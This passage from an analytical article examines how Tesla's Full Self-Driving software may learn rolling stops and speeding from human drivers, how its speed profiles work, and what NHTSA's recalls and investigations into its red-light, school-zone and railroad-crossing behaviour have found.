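A more recent study, *Glucose Control, Sleep, Obesity, and Real-World Driver Safety at Stop Intersections* (2022), used cameras and sensors in the participants' own cars. It concerns drivers with type 1 diabetes and counted 1,140 full stops in 3,004 approaches, or 38 percent. A full stop meant at least two seconds at rest, and the study excluded approaches where another vehicle or a pedestrian affected the driver's speed.

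These results support Elluswamy's general point that most people don't stop fully at an empty intersection. But his figure of 0.5 percent is lower than all of them, and only the end of Trinkaus's series comes close. The signs Trinkaus watched were there mainly to slow traffic and discourage shortcuts, and drivers tend to ignore signs they consider unnecessary.

The definition of a stop probably explains some of the difference. A person at the roadside can't easily tell a stationary car from one creeping at half a mile per hour, so one traffic-engineering worksheet has a category called "practically stopped" for speeds from 0 to 3 mph. Tesla can read the speed from the car itself, so it may record a creeping car as a failure when an observer would count it as stopped. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency also considers where the car stops, and gives only partial credit for a complete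 stop on the crosswalk or past the line.

The 0.5 percent may also refer to drivers rather than stops. Notebookcheck reports that 0.5 percent of drivers stop completely "at all stop signs". If every driver stopped fully 15 percent of the time, as in Feest's study, and each stop were independent of the others, only 0.34 percent of drivers (0.15³) would stop fully at three signs in a row. Real drivers are more consistent than that, but the share who always stop fully must still be smaller than the share of stops that are complete. Tesla has not published the data, so this remains a guess.

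Traffic also strongly affects whether drivers stop. Mounce (1981), also on the blog's list, made 2,830 observations at 66 intersections and found more violations where the major road was quiet and where drivers had an unrestricted view. McKelvie found that most drivers stopped when another vehicle was nearby and only slowed when the road seemed clear. A network that copies them could learn to stop mainly for other cars rather than for the sign.

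### Making a rare stop count

Suppose Tesla has a million recordings of cars passing stop signs. At 0.5 percent, 5,000 of them show a full stop and 995,000 do not. Tesla could teach the network the rare behavior by multiplying the training loss on each full-stop clip by some weight $w$. Full stops then make up this share of the total training weight:

$$q = \frac{5{,}000\,w}{5{,}000\,w + 995{,}000}$$

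For $q$ to reach 99 percent, $w$ must be 99 × 199 = 19,701. Each full stop has to count about 19,700 times as much as a rolling one. The weight depends heavily on how common full stops are to begin with:

| Full stops in the recordings | Weight needed for a 50% share | Weight needed for a 99% share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Elluswamy) | 199 | 19,701 |
| 4.6% (Lebbon and colleagues) | 21 | 2,053 |
| 15% (Feest) | 5.7 | 561 |
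| 38% (the in-car study) | 1.6 | 162 |

Even if 99 percent of the drivers in the training data stop fully, a policy trained on them may not always do so. A policy that draws its behavior from the learned probabilities would still roll through one stop sign in a hundred. A policy that learns a single speed by squared error would average the two habits, so if the rolling drivers do 5 mph, it would do 0.05 mph, or just under an inch per second. No passenger would notice, but this would not count as a stop under Arizona's traffic code, for example, which defines a required stop as "complete cessation from movement".

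Heavy weighting also means that the network learns its stops from very few people. With a weight of 19,701, the million clips carry about as much statistical information as 5,100 equally weighted ones, so any unusual behavior among the 5,000 full stoppers has much more influence on the network. If 250 of them sat at the sign for ten seconds because they were reading a message or letting a passenger out, their clips would make up one in 4,000 of the raw data but about one in 20 after reweighting. The network could then learn to wait there for no visible reason.

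Misplaced stops could get into the training data in the same way. Some drivers stop past the line because a hedge or a parked van blocks their view from behind it. If these drivers are overrepresented among those who stop fully, the car may learn to stop on the crosswalk. It might also learn to stop where it doesn't need to, such as at a sign facing a different street.

Tesla could also collect real full stops from cars on the road. If drivers stop fully on 0.5 percent of passes through stop signs, a million full stops would require 200 million passes. Tesla could collect data from almost two million cars in 2023, so each would need to make about 100 passes, which takes less than three weeks at five or six stop signs a day. Software in the car could flag each time the speed reached zero near a sign, and Tesla could then keep only short stops made behind the line. This would address both the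 small sample and the strange waits.

Tesla could also edit the recorded paths so that they end in a full stop, or penalize rolling stops in simulation. A hand-written instruction to hold the brake would be simplest, but Musk said the new software had none. He did not explain what "artificially" training the system involved.

### Signs of overcorrection

Musk tapped the accelerator at a four-way stop in April 2023, which suggests that he found an early build of version 12 too hesitant. But one tap doesn't show that the car waited unusually long or stopped in the wrong place.

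Some of the 103 Tesla users whom Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed switched off the older software because it crept forward at intersections. Written rules still controlled most of the driving in those cars, so reweighted video cannot explain the creeping. Some users intervened because the car rolled through a stop sign, which Nordhoff and De Winter call "an illegal yet accepted human behavior". People who are used to rolling may find even a lawful stop slow, so complaints about long stops in a later version would be weak evidence of reweighting.

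Good measurements of how version 12 and its successors stop at stop signs seem to be lacking, though they would not be hard to make. *Benchmarking Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* (2025) describes field tests of a simpler Tesla function, separate from FSD. The researchers ran the car repeatedly through one intersection on a road with a 50 mph limit, setting its desired speed to 50, 45, 35 and 25 mph, and recorded how it stopped for the sign. At another stop sign, they let the car stop completely at the line and then confirmed that it could go.

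Someone could do the same with successive releases of FSD, recording the car's lowest speed at each stop sign, how far from the line it reached that speed and how long it waited. If the car stopped completely when cross traffic was present but not when the road was empty, the network would probably still be copying human drivers. If it always stopped completely but waited oddly long or stopped in the wrong place, that would suggest a flaw in the special training.

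### The federal study

Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from 'rules-based' approach*, a summary of Isaacson's account, mentions an ongoing federal study of whether self-driving cars should be allowed to imitate human driving that doesn't strictly follow traffic rules, such as creeping at stop signs. It attributes the study to the "National Highway Safety Board", but no agency has that name. Isaacson may have meant NHTSA or the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes and makes recommendations but cannot order a recall. No results from such a study appear to be public.

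The 2022 recall remains the clearest guide to NHTSA's view of deliberate rolling stops, though it covered only one function in one company's test software and did not set a general rule for automated cars. The investigation NHTSA opened in 2025 indicates that the agency still regards illegal driving by FSD as a possible defect. But that investigation concerns much more dangerous behavior, such as running red lights, so it is poor evidence of whether NHTSA would still object in late 2026 to a car that rolls through an empty intersection at 2 mph.

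## Speeding, aggressive merging and Tesla's driving profiles

After the 2022 recall, Tesla stopped offering rolling stops as a setting but kept the settings that let FSD exceed the speed limit. Owners used to choose how far above the limit the car could go, but since October 2025 they have chosen a named driving style, and the software sets the speed.

### From a speed offset to speed profiles

In early 2023 NHTSA objected to how FSD used the speed offset, the percentage over the limit that the owner chooses. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), which covered 362,758 cars, lists four situations in which FSD Beta might break traffic laws or customs. One is when the car adjusts its speed in certain variable speed zones, based on the signs it has detected and the driver's offset. In its recall letter, NHTSA wrote that software allowing a car to exceed the limit increases the risk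 of a crash.

Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis but released an update. The company promised only to improve how FSD drove in those conditions, and the offset remained.

FSD later began to exceed the maximum speed set by the owner. Armstrong reports in *Tesla FSD Beta v12 Adds New Automatic Speed Setting* that version 11.4.7 could do so temporarily, displaying the message "Maintaining speed for traffic flow". Version 12 added an option called Automatic Set Speed Offset. Armstrong quotes Tesla's menu text, which describes it as driving at the speed that the system "determines is most natural". The system based this speed on the type of road, traffic, conditions, the speed limit and the owner's driving profile. In at least one early build, the ceiling seems to have been 50 percent over the detected speed limit.

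Version 12.5.6 introduced the profiles Chill, Standard and Hurry, at first only for highways. Tesla engineer Phil Duan explained them to FSD tester Chuck Cook, whose summary appears in Tesla Oracle's *FSD 12.5.6*. Chill stayed in the slower lanes, while Hurry moved to the faster ones and drove closer to the maximum speed the owner had selected. The owner therefore set driving style and maximum speed separately. Tesla's manual from before version 14 still included both settings and explained that the maximum speed caps the car's speed but does not determine it.

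Version 14 removed the driver's control over the maximum speed. Tesla says in the release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, that the scroll wheel now changes the driving profile instead of setting a precise speed offset, and that more assertive profiles have a higher maximum speed.

Some owners immediately disliked losing the speed cap. vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11695916* (2025) reproduces a complaint from the owner of a new Model Y, who could previously cap the car's speed at 10 or 15 percent over the limit. The owner wrote that without the cap, the Standard profile often sped on highways and changed lanes aggressively to pass slower cars.

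Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor, got a speeding ticket in Quebec in July 2026. In *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ got me a speeding ticket* (Electrek, 2026), he writes that he had turned FSD on less than two minutes earlier to show it to two friends, and that it reached 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone in the Standard profile. He accepts responsibility for the ticket, but he used to set the car's speed offset to 15 km/h above the limit, which would have held it to about 65 km/h.

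Elluswamy rejected requests to bring the control back. On August 3, 2026, he called it "an anti pattern", a programmers' term for a common solution that does more harm than good. He said Tesla was working on learning each user's "implied preferences" instead. Teslarati's *Tesla’s AI lead doubles down on FSD’s speed strategy* collects the replies. One owner said Tesla should then accept liability for speeding tickets, and another said wrong speed zones were his main reason for disengaging FSD in Australia.

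The owner who wanted liability to move has a point. A driver who sets a 10 percent offset has decided to break the speed limit by up to that much, but one who selects Standard hasn't agreed to any particular speed and may learn how fast the car will go only when it is already 28 km/h over the limit.

### What each profile changes

Tesla describes five profiles in the version 14 manual, and the release notes add a little:

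| Profile | Speed | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth | under the speed limit | more conservative lane choice than Chill |
| Chill | not stated | slower lanes, minimal lane changes |
| Standard | "normal speed", adjusted to the flow of traffic | not stated |
| Hurry | faster | more frequent |
| Mad Max | faster than Hurry | more frequent than Hurry |

In another edition of the manual, Tesla says Sloth drives "at or below" the limit. Tesla gives no speed in miles per hour, or percentage over the limit, for any profile. Owners have to find out by driving, and what they find changes between releases. After trying version 14.2.1, Teslarati thought Hurry was limited to about 10 mph over the limit on highways. In January 2026, the same outlet complained that Mad Max drove 32 mph in a 35 mph zone while the traffic ahead pulled away.

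Tesla also made the default driving slower in January, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026), and the manual now lists Sloth as the default profile. But the car keeps the owner's last choice, so anyone who switches to Hurry will start the next trip in Hurry.

Tesla doesn't say whether the profiles affect gap acceptance, the smallest space between other cars that FSD will move into. InsideEVs reports that the older Chill, Average and Assertive profiles controlled following distance and lane changes made to gain speed, with Chill leaving more room to the car ahead.

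A profile that changes lanes more often in heavy traffic probably accepts smaller gaps, because large ones are scarce. Suppose 1,200 cars an hour pass in the next lane, one every three seconds on average, and they arrive at random. The share of gaps longer than $t$ seconds is then $e^{-t/3}$, which is about 14 percent for six seconds, 26 percent for four, and 51 percent for two. A driver who will take a four-second gap has about twice as many to choose from as one who insists on six. Tesla could also make the car change lanes more often without accepting smaller gaps, by having it pass vehicles only slightly slower than itself.

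Aggressive merging is harder to call a violation than speeding. US traffic codes generally require lane changes to be reasonably safe but don't set a minimum gap, so an officer must judge each case. Joey Klender, who tests FSD for Teslarati, wrote that he sometimes had to switch down to the Hurry profile because the car tried to pass slower traffic on the right. He disliked this, but passing on the right is often legal on multilane American highways.

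### NHTSA's response to "Mad Max"

Tesla included a Mad Max mode in beta testing in 2018 and removed it after a public outcry, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation*. Tesla brought the name back in FSD version 14.1.2, which owners began receiving around October 16, 2025, according to a post quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*. NHTSA had opened its investigation of FSD's traffic violations earlier that month.

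Tesla promoted the mode by reposting a description of it weaving "through traffic at an incredible pace, all while still being super smooth", which recommended it to people who were running late. *US agency acts over reports of Tesla 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (Shepardson, 2025) reported on October 24 that NHTSA was in contact with Tesla to gather more information. The agency again said that the driver is responsible for obeying traffic law. Tesla did not immediately comment.

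The statement describes only a request for information, though some headlines called it an investigation. No recall or formal finding about Mad Max appears to have followed. The profile was still in the release notes for a 2026 version, which are reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.4.5*.

This is hard to reconcile with NHTSA's statement in the rolling-stop recall that intentional design choices can be unsafe defects. A mode that Tesla advertises for getting through traffic faster is at least as intentional as the rolling stops. The agency may see speeding differently because ordinary cruise control can also exceed the limit. That comparison fits version 14 less well than the old offset, because the driver no longer chooses a number.

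### Which part comes from human drivers

Tesla designed FSD's ability to exceed the speed limit. It wrote the driving profiles, ranked them by speed and decided that four of the five need not stay under the limit. The car's behavior also changes when the owner changes the setting, as one would expect if the speeding were designed. Tesla can set firmer limits. According to The Driven, the Australian release of June 2026 offered Sloth, Chill, Standard and Hurry, but not Mad Max. In Europe, Tesla is cutting the permitted margin over the limit from 50 to 10 percent (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*).

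FSD's speed within those bounds may still depend on how people drive. According to Tesla's manual, the car uses the profile, navigation data, posted limits, the speed of other vehicles and "historical data from other Tesla vehicles". If most Tesla drivers do 45 on a road with a 35 mph limit, the historical data could raise FSD's speed there even if the neural network had learned nothing about speeding. Tesla doesn't say whether it excludes data from cars that were running FSD. If it includes them, FSD's speed is partly based on speeds it chose earlier.

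Speeding is common among human drivers, so a system trained on them could learn to copy it. In recent editions of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's annual survey, roughly half of US drivers admitted driving 15 mph over the limit on a freeway in the past month, and more than a third admitted driving 10 mph over on a residential street. These figures count people who did it at least once, so they don't measure the share of cars speeding at any moment. They may also be too low, because they are self-reported. NHTSA counted 11,775 deaths in speeding-related crashes in 2023, or 29 percent of all US traffic deaths.

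Tesla has not explained how it trains the profiles. One way would be to sort the demonstrations by how fast and how assertively people drove, then label each one with its group for training. On the invented road from earlier, where half the drivers did 36 mph and half did 44 in a 35 zone, the network would learn to drive at 36 in Chill and 44 in Hurry. Both speeds would come from human drivers, although Tesla would have designed the choice between them. Sloth would need something extra, such as a hand-written speed cap, because nobody on that road drove below the limit.

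FSD is more likely to inherit merging style than speed from human drivers, because merging style is hard to write as a rule. When a person forces their way into a gap, the driver behind usually brakes and nothing else happens. A network trained on thousands of such merges would learn that they work, because very few in the recordings ended in a crash. A grader looking for a smooth ride might even approve of them, since the discomfort falls on someone in another car. This account is plausible but can't be confirmed without Tesla's data, and a penalty for delay in simulation could teach the same habit.

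The cause of a single case like Lambert's ticket is hard to trace. Other owners told him that FSD has the same problem on that road, so a one-off glitch is unlikely. Local drivers may usually go well over 50 km/h there, and the fleet's history or the network may reflect that. The software might also have the wrong limit for the road. A cap of 50 percent above a detected limit of 50 km/h would have kept the car to 75 km/h, but it reached 78. Either version 14 has no such cap in North America, or the software was using a higher limit.

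Elluswamy's plan to learn each user's implied preferences would add another way for the software to pick up speeding from drivers. If someone presses the accelerator whenever the car keeps to the speed limit, the software could learn to speed for that person. Tesla would see fewer interventions, and the car would break the law about as often as its owner does.

### Speeding in the first Robotaxis

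A Robotaxi has no owner at the wheel to choose a profile, so Tesla is responsible for whatever speed setting the car uses. The company began offering paid rides in Austin on June 22, 2025, with about a dozen Model Ys, each with a human observer in the front. Los Angeles Times' *Tesla Robotaxi videos show speeding, driving into wrong lane* (2025) describes two clips of speeding from that day. In a video by Sawyer Merritt, a Tesla investor, the car reached 35 mph shortly after passing a 30 mph sign. The YouTuber Herbert Ong was livestreaming when his Robotaxi drove 39 mph in a 35 mph zone. He called the speed "perfect" because it matched the traffic.

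These speeds were slightly over the limit, by 17 and 11 percent, and many people would have driven the same way. The system seems more likely to have been allowed a margin or to have copied a human habit than to have missed a sign, though two clips from enthusiasts can't show how common the behavior was.

NHTSA contacted Tesla about the launch videos. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025) quotes the agency's statement that it does not approve new vehicle systems in advance and instead investigates possible defects afterwards. On July 1, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with further questions. Tesla answered in meetings later that month and asked for confidentiality, and no public version of the answers was available, according to Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxi in Austin Last Month* (2025). Tesla has not said publicly how far over the speed limit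 it lets a Robotaxi drive, though it may have told NHTSA.

### Is it safer to keep up with traffic?

Ong's defense of his Robotaxi is common, and even Lambert agrees with it up to a point. Lambert wrote that nobody wants a robot doing exactly 50 in a 50 zone while everyone else does 60. The safety argument for keeping up with traffic is that differences in speed cause crashes. A slow car forces others to brake, tailgate and change lanes around it, so a car that sticks to the limit could cause more danger than it avoids.

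Simple arithmetic supports part of this. Suppose $q$ cars an hour travel in the same direction at speed $u$, and one car drives at speed $v$. It needs $1/v$ hours to cover a mile and the others need $1/u$, so the number of cars that pass it, or that it passes, in each mile is

$$n = q\left|\frac{1}{v}-\frac{1}{u}\right|$$

On a 35 mph road where everyone else does 44, with 600 cars an hour, this gives:

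| Car's speed (mph) | Passes per mile in traffic | Passes per mile on an empty road | Kinetic energy compared with 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 3.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 44 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 54 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.4 |

A car that matches the speed of traffic avoids being passed but carries 60 percent more energy into any crash. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how dangerous each pass is. Most passes are routine on a freeway with several lanes, but on a two-lane road an impatient driver may pull into the oncoming lane, which is much more dangerous.

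The classic evidence for the argument is David Solomon's 1964 study of main rural highways in the United States. Solomon found that drivers near the average speed had the fewest crashes per mile, and the rate rose for both slower and faster drivers. However, many of the slow cars were probably slowing for a turn or had just entered the road. When researchers in Indiana later excluded turning vehicles, much of the extra risk of driving slowly disappeared. Solomon also found that crashes at higher speeds were more severe.

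A study from Adelaide, Australia, gives the argument less support. In 1997 Craig Kloeden and colleagues compared cars involved in injury crashes with other cars passing the same places, on roads with a 60 km/h limit. The risk of such a crash roughly doubled with each additional 5 km/h above 60. They found no clear increase for cars traveling below the average speed. The two studies could both be right, because city streets have more crossings and pedestrians than the highways Solomon studied, but FSD drives on both kinds of road.

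The case for matching speed is strongest when a car merges onto a freeway. If the car enters 20 mph slower than traffic, a driver behind it who brakes gently, at 2 m/s², needs about 66 feet of extra room to avoid a collision. If it enters 10 mph slower, the driver needs about 16 feet. A car held to a 55 mph limit while merging into 70 mph traffic would be a nuisance and possibly a danger.

Keeping up with traffic can't justify everything the profiles do. Hurry and Mad Max are for passing other cars, and a car doing 54 mph in 44 mph traffic creates a 10 mph speed difference. On an empty road there is no traffic to match, so each mile per hour over the limit adds kinetic energy and stopping distance without preventing any passes. A car doing 44 mph there may have learned that speed from drivers who were keeping up with traffic, or from drivers who liked going fast.

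Cars running FSD are also part of the traffic they match. Roughly one in every hundred vehicles on US roads has had the software, and if all of them keep up with drivers who speed, fewer cars are left to slow traffic down. If they stayed near the limit instead, they would annoy other drivers but might slow them down a little.

### School zones and petition DP26010

Near a school, the people most at risk are on foot, and having every car go the same speed does not protect them. Suppose a child steps out 34 feet ahead of a car going 20 mph. If the car brakes hard after half a second, it stops just in time. A car going 35 mph, with the same delay and the same brakes, would still be going about 32 mph when it reached the child. Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation estimated that about a quarter of pedestrians hit at that speed die.

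On September 23, 2026, NHTSA received a petition asking it to investigate whether Tesla's Robotaxis speed in active school zones. It opened a file, DP26010, on October 9. The file covers an estimated 1,000 model year 2026 Robotaxis, both Model Ys and Cybercabs, with the automated driving system engaged. NHTSA lists four incidents and no crashes, injuries or deaths. Three of the incidents come from social media videos submitted with the petition. The fourth comes from a report in NHTSA's complaint records, which may be the petition itself, since the petition has a complaint number.

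The fleet estimate is also uncertain. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, notes that volunteer trackers had counted only a few dozen active cars in June. He suspects NHTSA is counting every vehicle Tesla has registered for the service in Texas, including ones that aren't carrying passengers.

NHTSA has 120 days from receiving a petition to grant or deny it, which gives it until about January 21, 2027. It had not decided by mid-October, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026). No decision appears to have come out by early December. If the agency grants the petition, it will open a formal defect investigation, which could end in a recall.

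School zones are a good place to test whether FSD has learned to speed from human drivers. The lower limit usually applies only at certain hours, when a beacon flashes, or when children are present, depending on the sign. Many drivers miss or ignore the lower limit, so recordings from active zones include both drivers who slowed down and drivers who didn't.

The possible causes predict different speeds. Take a 35 mph street with a 20 mph school limit, where everyone does 35 outside school hours. During school hours, half the drivers slow to 20 and the others only to 30. If the limit applies for two of the 16 hours in which people mostly drive, on 180 days a year, about 6 percent of the recordings come from an active zone. A policy trained with squared error would then behave as follows:

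| Cause of the speeding | Speed in the active zone (mph) |
|---|---|
| Tesla allows 10 percent over the limit | 22 |
| The policy recognizes an active zone and copies the drivers there | 25 |
| The policy cannot tell when the zone is active | about 34 |

A Robotaxi that slows partway for a flashing beacon, as people do, has probably learned this from human drivers, while one that passes at its normal speed has more likely missed or misunderstood the beacon. But if most local drivers also ignore the beacon, the network could detect it and still have learned from them not to slow down.

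Three videos are far too few to distinguish between these explanations. NHTSA would need Tesla's records of many trips past the same school, and measurements of how fast people drive there when the beacon is flashing.

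## The federal investigation of red lights and wrong-way driving

On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE25012) of FSD's traffic violations. The investigation is mainly about running red lights and driving toward oncoming traffic, which almost nobody defends, rather than more disputed behavior such as rolling stops and slight speeding. It covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars, every Tesla that has had FSD (Beta) or FSD (Supervised). A preliminary evaluation is the first formal stage of a defect investigation. NHTSA can then close the file or move on to an engineering analysis, a deeper technical review that often comes before a recall.

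### What the 58 reports allege

NHTSA began its investigation with 58 reports: 44 complaints from vehicle owners, 11 crash reports from Tesla, and three articles from MotorTrend, Business Insider and Forbes. Tesla filed its reports under the Standing General Order, which requires manufacturers to report certain crashes if driving automation was on within 30 seconds of impact. Altogether, NHTSA counted 14 crashes and 23 injuries, but no deaths.

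| Alleged behavior | Complaints | Crash reports | Press articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running or misreading a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane, or turning the wrong way onto a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| All reports in the file | 44 | 11 | 3 |

NHTSA warns that the numbers "are not cumulative", because some complaints allege more than one failure. The first three rows add up to 58 only by coincidence. They contain 12 crash reports when only 11 exist, and four articles when only three exist, so at least one of each appears in more than one row. The complaints in those rows add up to 42, so at least two complaints fit none of them.

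The red-light complaints vary in seriousness. Some owners wrote that the car stopped for a red light but started again before it turned green, and others wrote that it never fully stopped. Some reported that the screen showed the wrong color for the light, which doesn't necessarily mean that the car did anything illegal. In the complaints about wrong-way driving, drivers described cars that ended a turn in the opposing lanes, crossed a double-yellow line while going straight, or tried to turn onto a road past wrong-way signs.

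Several complainants said the car gave no warning of what it was about to do. According to a Xinhua report reposted in Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), one person who complained about traffic signals added that Tesla had neither acknowledged nor fixed the problem.

NHTSA counts owners' complaints before checking them, and an owner may be mistaken about the color of the light or whether FSD was on. The crash reports are better evidence because Tesla files them itself. In six of them, a car with FSD on entered an intersection against a red light and then collided with other vehicles. Four of those crashes injured someone.

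The counts are a poor measure of how often FSD breaks the law. There was one report for every 50,000 cars, but a driver who brakes in time has little reason to write to the government. The share of reports that involved a crash, 14 of 58, is also not the rate at which violations end in crashes, because all 11 of Tesla's reports were about crashes. Only three of the 44 complaints involved one.

### One intersection in Joppa

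Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA worked with the Maryland Transportation Authority and the state police before opening the investigation, and concluded that the problem "may be repeatable". The agency understands that Tesla has since acted to address the problem there.

Chance alone would rarely produce such a cluster. The United States has about 300,000 intersections with traffic lights. If the 25 red-light reports had been spread randomly among them, the probability that at least two shared an intersection would be about 1 in 1,000. The real probability is higher, because Teslas are concentrated in certain places and one driver can report the same intersection twice. Even so, something about the Joppa intersection probably made FSD fail there.

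NHTSA doesn't say what Tesla did. Retraining the network on recordings from Joppa might also improve the car's driving at other intersections with the same layout, but correcting the company's map of the Joppa intersection would not. A local fix also makes the failure harder for outsiders to study, because they can no longer reproduce it by driving there.

### How much time the driver has

Because the driver is legally responsible, NHTSA is looking in particular at whether FSD's unexpected actions "forestall the driver's supervision". Tesla's general position is that it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times, according to *Federal probe of Tesla self-driving system after reports of crashes* (Condon and Ott, 2025).

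Some arithmetic shows how hard this can be. Suppose FSD usually brakes for a red light at a steady rate $a$, and one day it doesn't begin. The driver notices, takes time $t$ to react, and then brakes hard at rate $b$. At speed $v$, the time between the moment when the car should have started braking and the last moment when the driver can notice and still stop at the line is

$$m = \frac{v}{2}\left(\frac{1}{a}-\frac{1}{b}\right) - t$$

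With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking at 6 m/s², this gives:

| Speed (mph) | Time to notice if FSD usually brakes gently (2 m/s²) | Time to notice if it usually brakes firmly (3 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.7 s | none, already 0.4 s too late |
| 40 | 1.5 s | 0 s |
| 50 | 2.2 s | 0.4 s |

If the car usually brakes gently, a driver at 40 mph has a second and a half to notice that it hasn't started braking. If it usually brakes firmly, even a fully attentive driver who waits to see whether it will stop has waited too long to stop it in time. Drivers can avoid this by braking early at every red light, but few people would pay for software that they had to override at every signal.

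NHTSA reports that in at least some of the crashes, FSD seems to have stopped completely and then driven into the intersection. An alert driver has a better chance of preventing a crash when the car starts from a stop. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s² and the driver brakes after 1.5 seconds, it stops about 10 feet past its starting point, probably in the crosswalk. If the driver takes three seconds, it stops about 39 feet past its starting point, in the path of cross traffic. People tend to relax once a car has stopped at a red light, so a slow reaction is quite likely.

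### The letter of December 3, 2025

Eight weeks after opening the investigation, NHTSA sent Tesla a formal list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four press articles. News of the investigation may have prompted some of the 18 additional complaints. The letter also defines the alleged defect more broadly than the opening document does, to include violations at railroad crossings and cases in which FSD did not adequately warn the driver.

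The letter contains eleven requests:

1. a list of every car with FSD, including its hardware and software
2. monthly totals, including miles driven with FSD on and off
3. the number of complaints, crashes, claims and lawsuits that may relate to the defect
4. details of each incident, including the software version, the map version, any alert and how long before the violation it came, with the car's logs and video
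5. for each crash, a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation
6. how much each of the cars involved had used FSD
7. every warning that FSD gives when it may be about to break a traffic law
8. all of Tesla's tests and studies of the problem
9. every change Tesla has made that relates to it, with the reasons
10. how FSD detects and responds to signals, signs, lane markings and railroad crossings
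11. Tesla's own assessment, including causes and whether an attentive driver can intervene

Request 5 would probably reveal the most about individual crashes. It requires Tesla to state which signals and signs the software perceived, whether it perceived them correctly, whether they conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. The answer should show whether the software misidentified a red light as green. Requests 2 and 3 together would let NHTSA calculate reported violations per mile, which nobody outside Tesla can do now.

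None of NHTSA's eleven requests explicitly mentions training data, though its definition of FSD includes the "data" that contributes to the system's performance. Tesla might mention training in its answers about software changes or causes, for example by saying that it retrained the network on more recordings of turn-only lanes. But NHTSA doesn't ask in the letter how often the recorded drivers broke the law, or how Tesla's labelers graded clips in which they did.

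NHTSA may not need to know why a car runs red lights to decide whether it is unsafe, because a car that learned to run them is as dangerous as one that misreads them. The cause matters more for judging whether a fix will last. For every relevant change, NHTSA asks whether Tesla intends to file a recall and, if not, what its technical or legal grounds are.

### Extensions, and no public answers

Tesla was supposed to answer by January 19, 2026. A week before that, it asked for more time on everything except the list of cars. It had searched its records for words that people might use to describe a traffic violation, and still had 8,313 results to read by hand, at about 300 a day. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) approved the request. Three more extensions followed:

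| Date granted | Answers postponed | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| January 15 | requests 2 to 11 | February 23 |
| February 20 | incident details, with vehicle data and video (4) | March 9 |
| March 4 | tests and software changes (8 and 9) | April 13 |
| March 20 | accounts of crashes (5) | in stages, from March 27 to April 17 |

Tesla told NHTSA that many of the 8,313 items its search returned had nothing to do with traffic violations, so people had to read them all. At 300 a day, this would take 28 working days. Tesla also complained that the deadline overlapped with the holidays and two other large NHTSA requests, and that answering all three in such quick succession was "unduly burdensome".

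Writing up the incidents for requests 4 to 6 was expected to be slower than searching for them, with Tesla planning on about ten a week. At that pace, the 80 reports NHTSA already had would take eight weeks, if each described a separate incident. When Tesla requested a second extension, it expected to finish its list of incidents on February 20, which was also the day NHTSA granted the request. The length of that list would be the best available count of FSD's suspected violations, but it does not appear to be public.

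The March 4 extension also narrowed what Tesla has to hand over. According to NHTSA, the two sides agreed that Tesla's answers about tests and software changes would cover only FSD (Supervised). Tesla therefore doesn't have to describe its work on the earlier FSD (Beta), which relied on hand-written driving rules for most of its history. This makes a comparison of red-light running before and after version 12 less likely. Such a comparison would help show whether learning from human drivers made red-light running more or less common.

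On March 20, NHTSA granted the last extension, which let Tesla deliver the crash data first and the narratives later, some of them only if the agency thought them necessary. Tesla's answers don't appear to be public. The letter lets the company claim confidentiality, but it must also supply a redacted version. Failing to respond fully could bring penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million, but there is no sign that NHTSA has imposed any.

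In late May 2026, Reuters reported that the investigation was one of four NHTSA still had open into FSD and Autopilot. No upgrade, closure or recall appears to have followed by early December, 14 months after the investigation began. It is probably still a preliminary evaluation, though NHTSA can work on an investigation for months without publishing anything.

Press reports sometimes describe the investigation of red lights and wrong-way driving as further along than it is. In August 2026, Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (2026) called it one step short of a formal recall demand. That description fits a separate investigation, EA26002, which covers FSD in fog and sun glare. NHTSA had already upgraded that investigation to an engineering analysis, as Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reported.

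### Railroad crossings

The August article was about Lei Xing, an auto journalist who shared dashcam video of his Tesla approaching a railroad crossing at 9 mph. The lights were flashing, the train was sounding its horn, and the video shows that the car was driving itself. It slowed but kept going, so Lei braked. He said the car was running version 14.3.7, the newest release at the time.

The car might still have stopped by itself, since hard braking from 9 mph takes only about four and a half feet. But no sensible driver would wait to find out, and from the supervising driver's point of view, a car that approaches a train this way has already failed.

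Other drivers' cars went further:

- On March 8, 2026, Laushi Liu posted a video of his Model 3 near West Covina, California, driving at 23 mph through barriers that had just come down, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ drives through railroad crossing barriers in viral video* (2026).
- In April, Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ crashed through railroad gate seconds before train* (2026) told the story of Joshua Brown, a Texas owner. He said his car had stopped at a lowered arm and then set off without warning, so he pressed the accelerator to get clear of the tracks.
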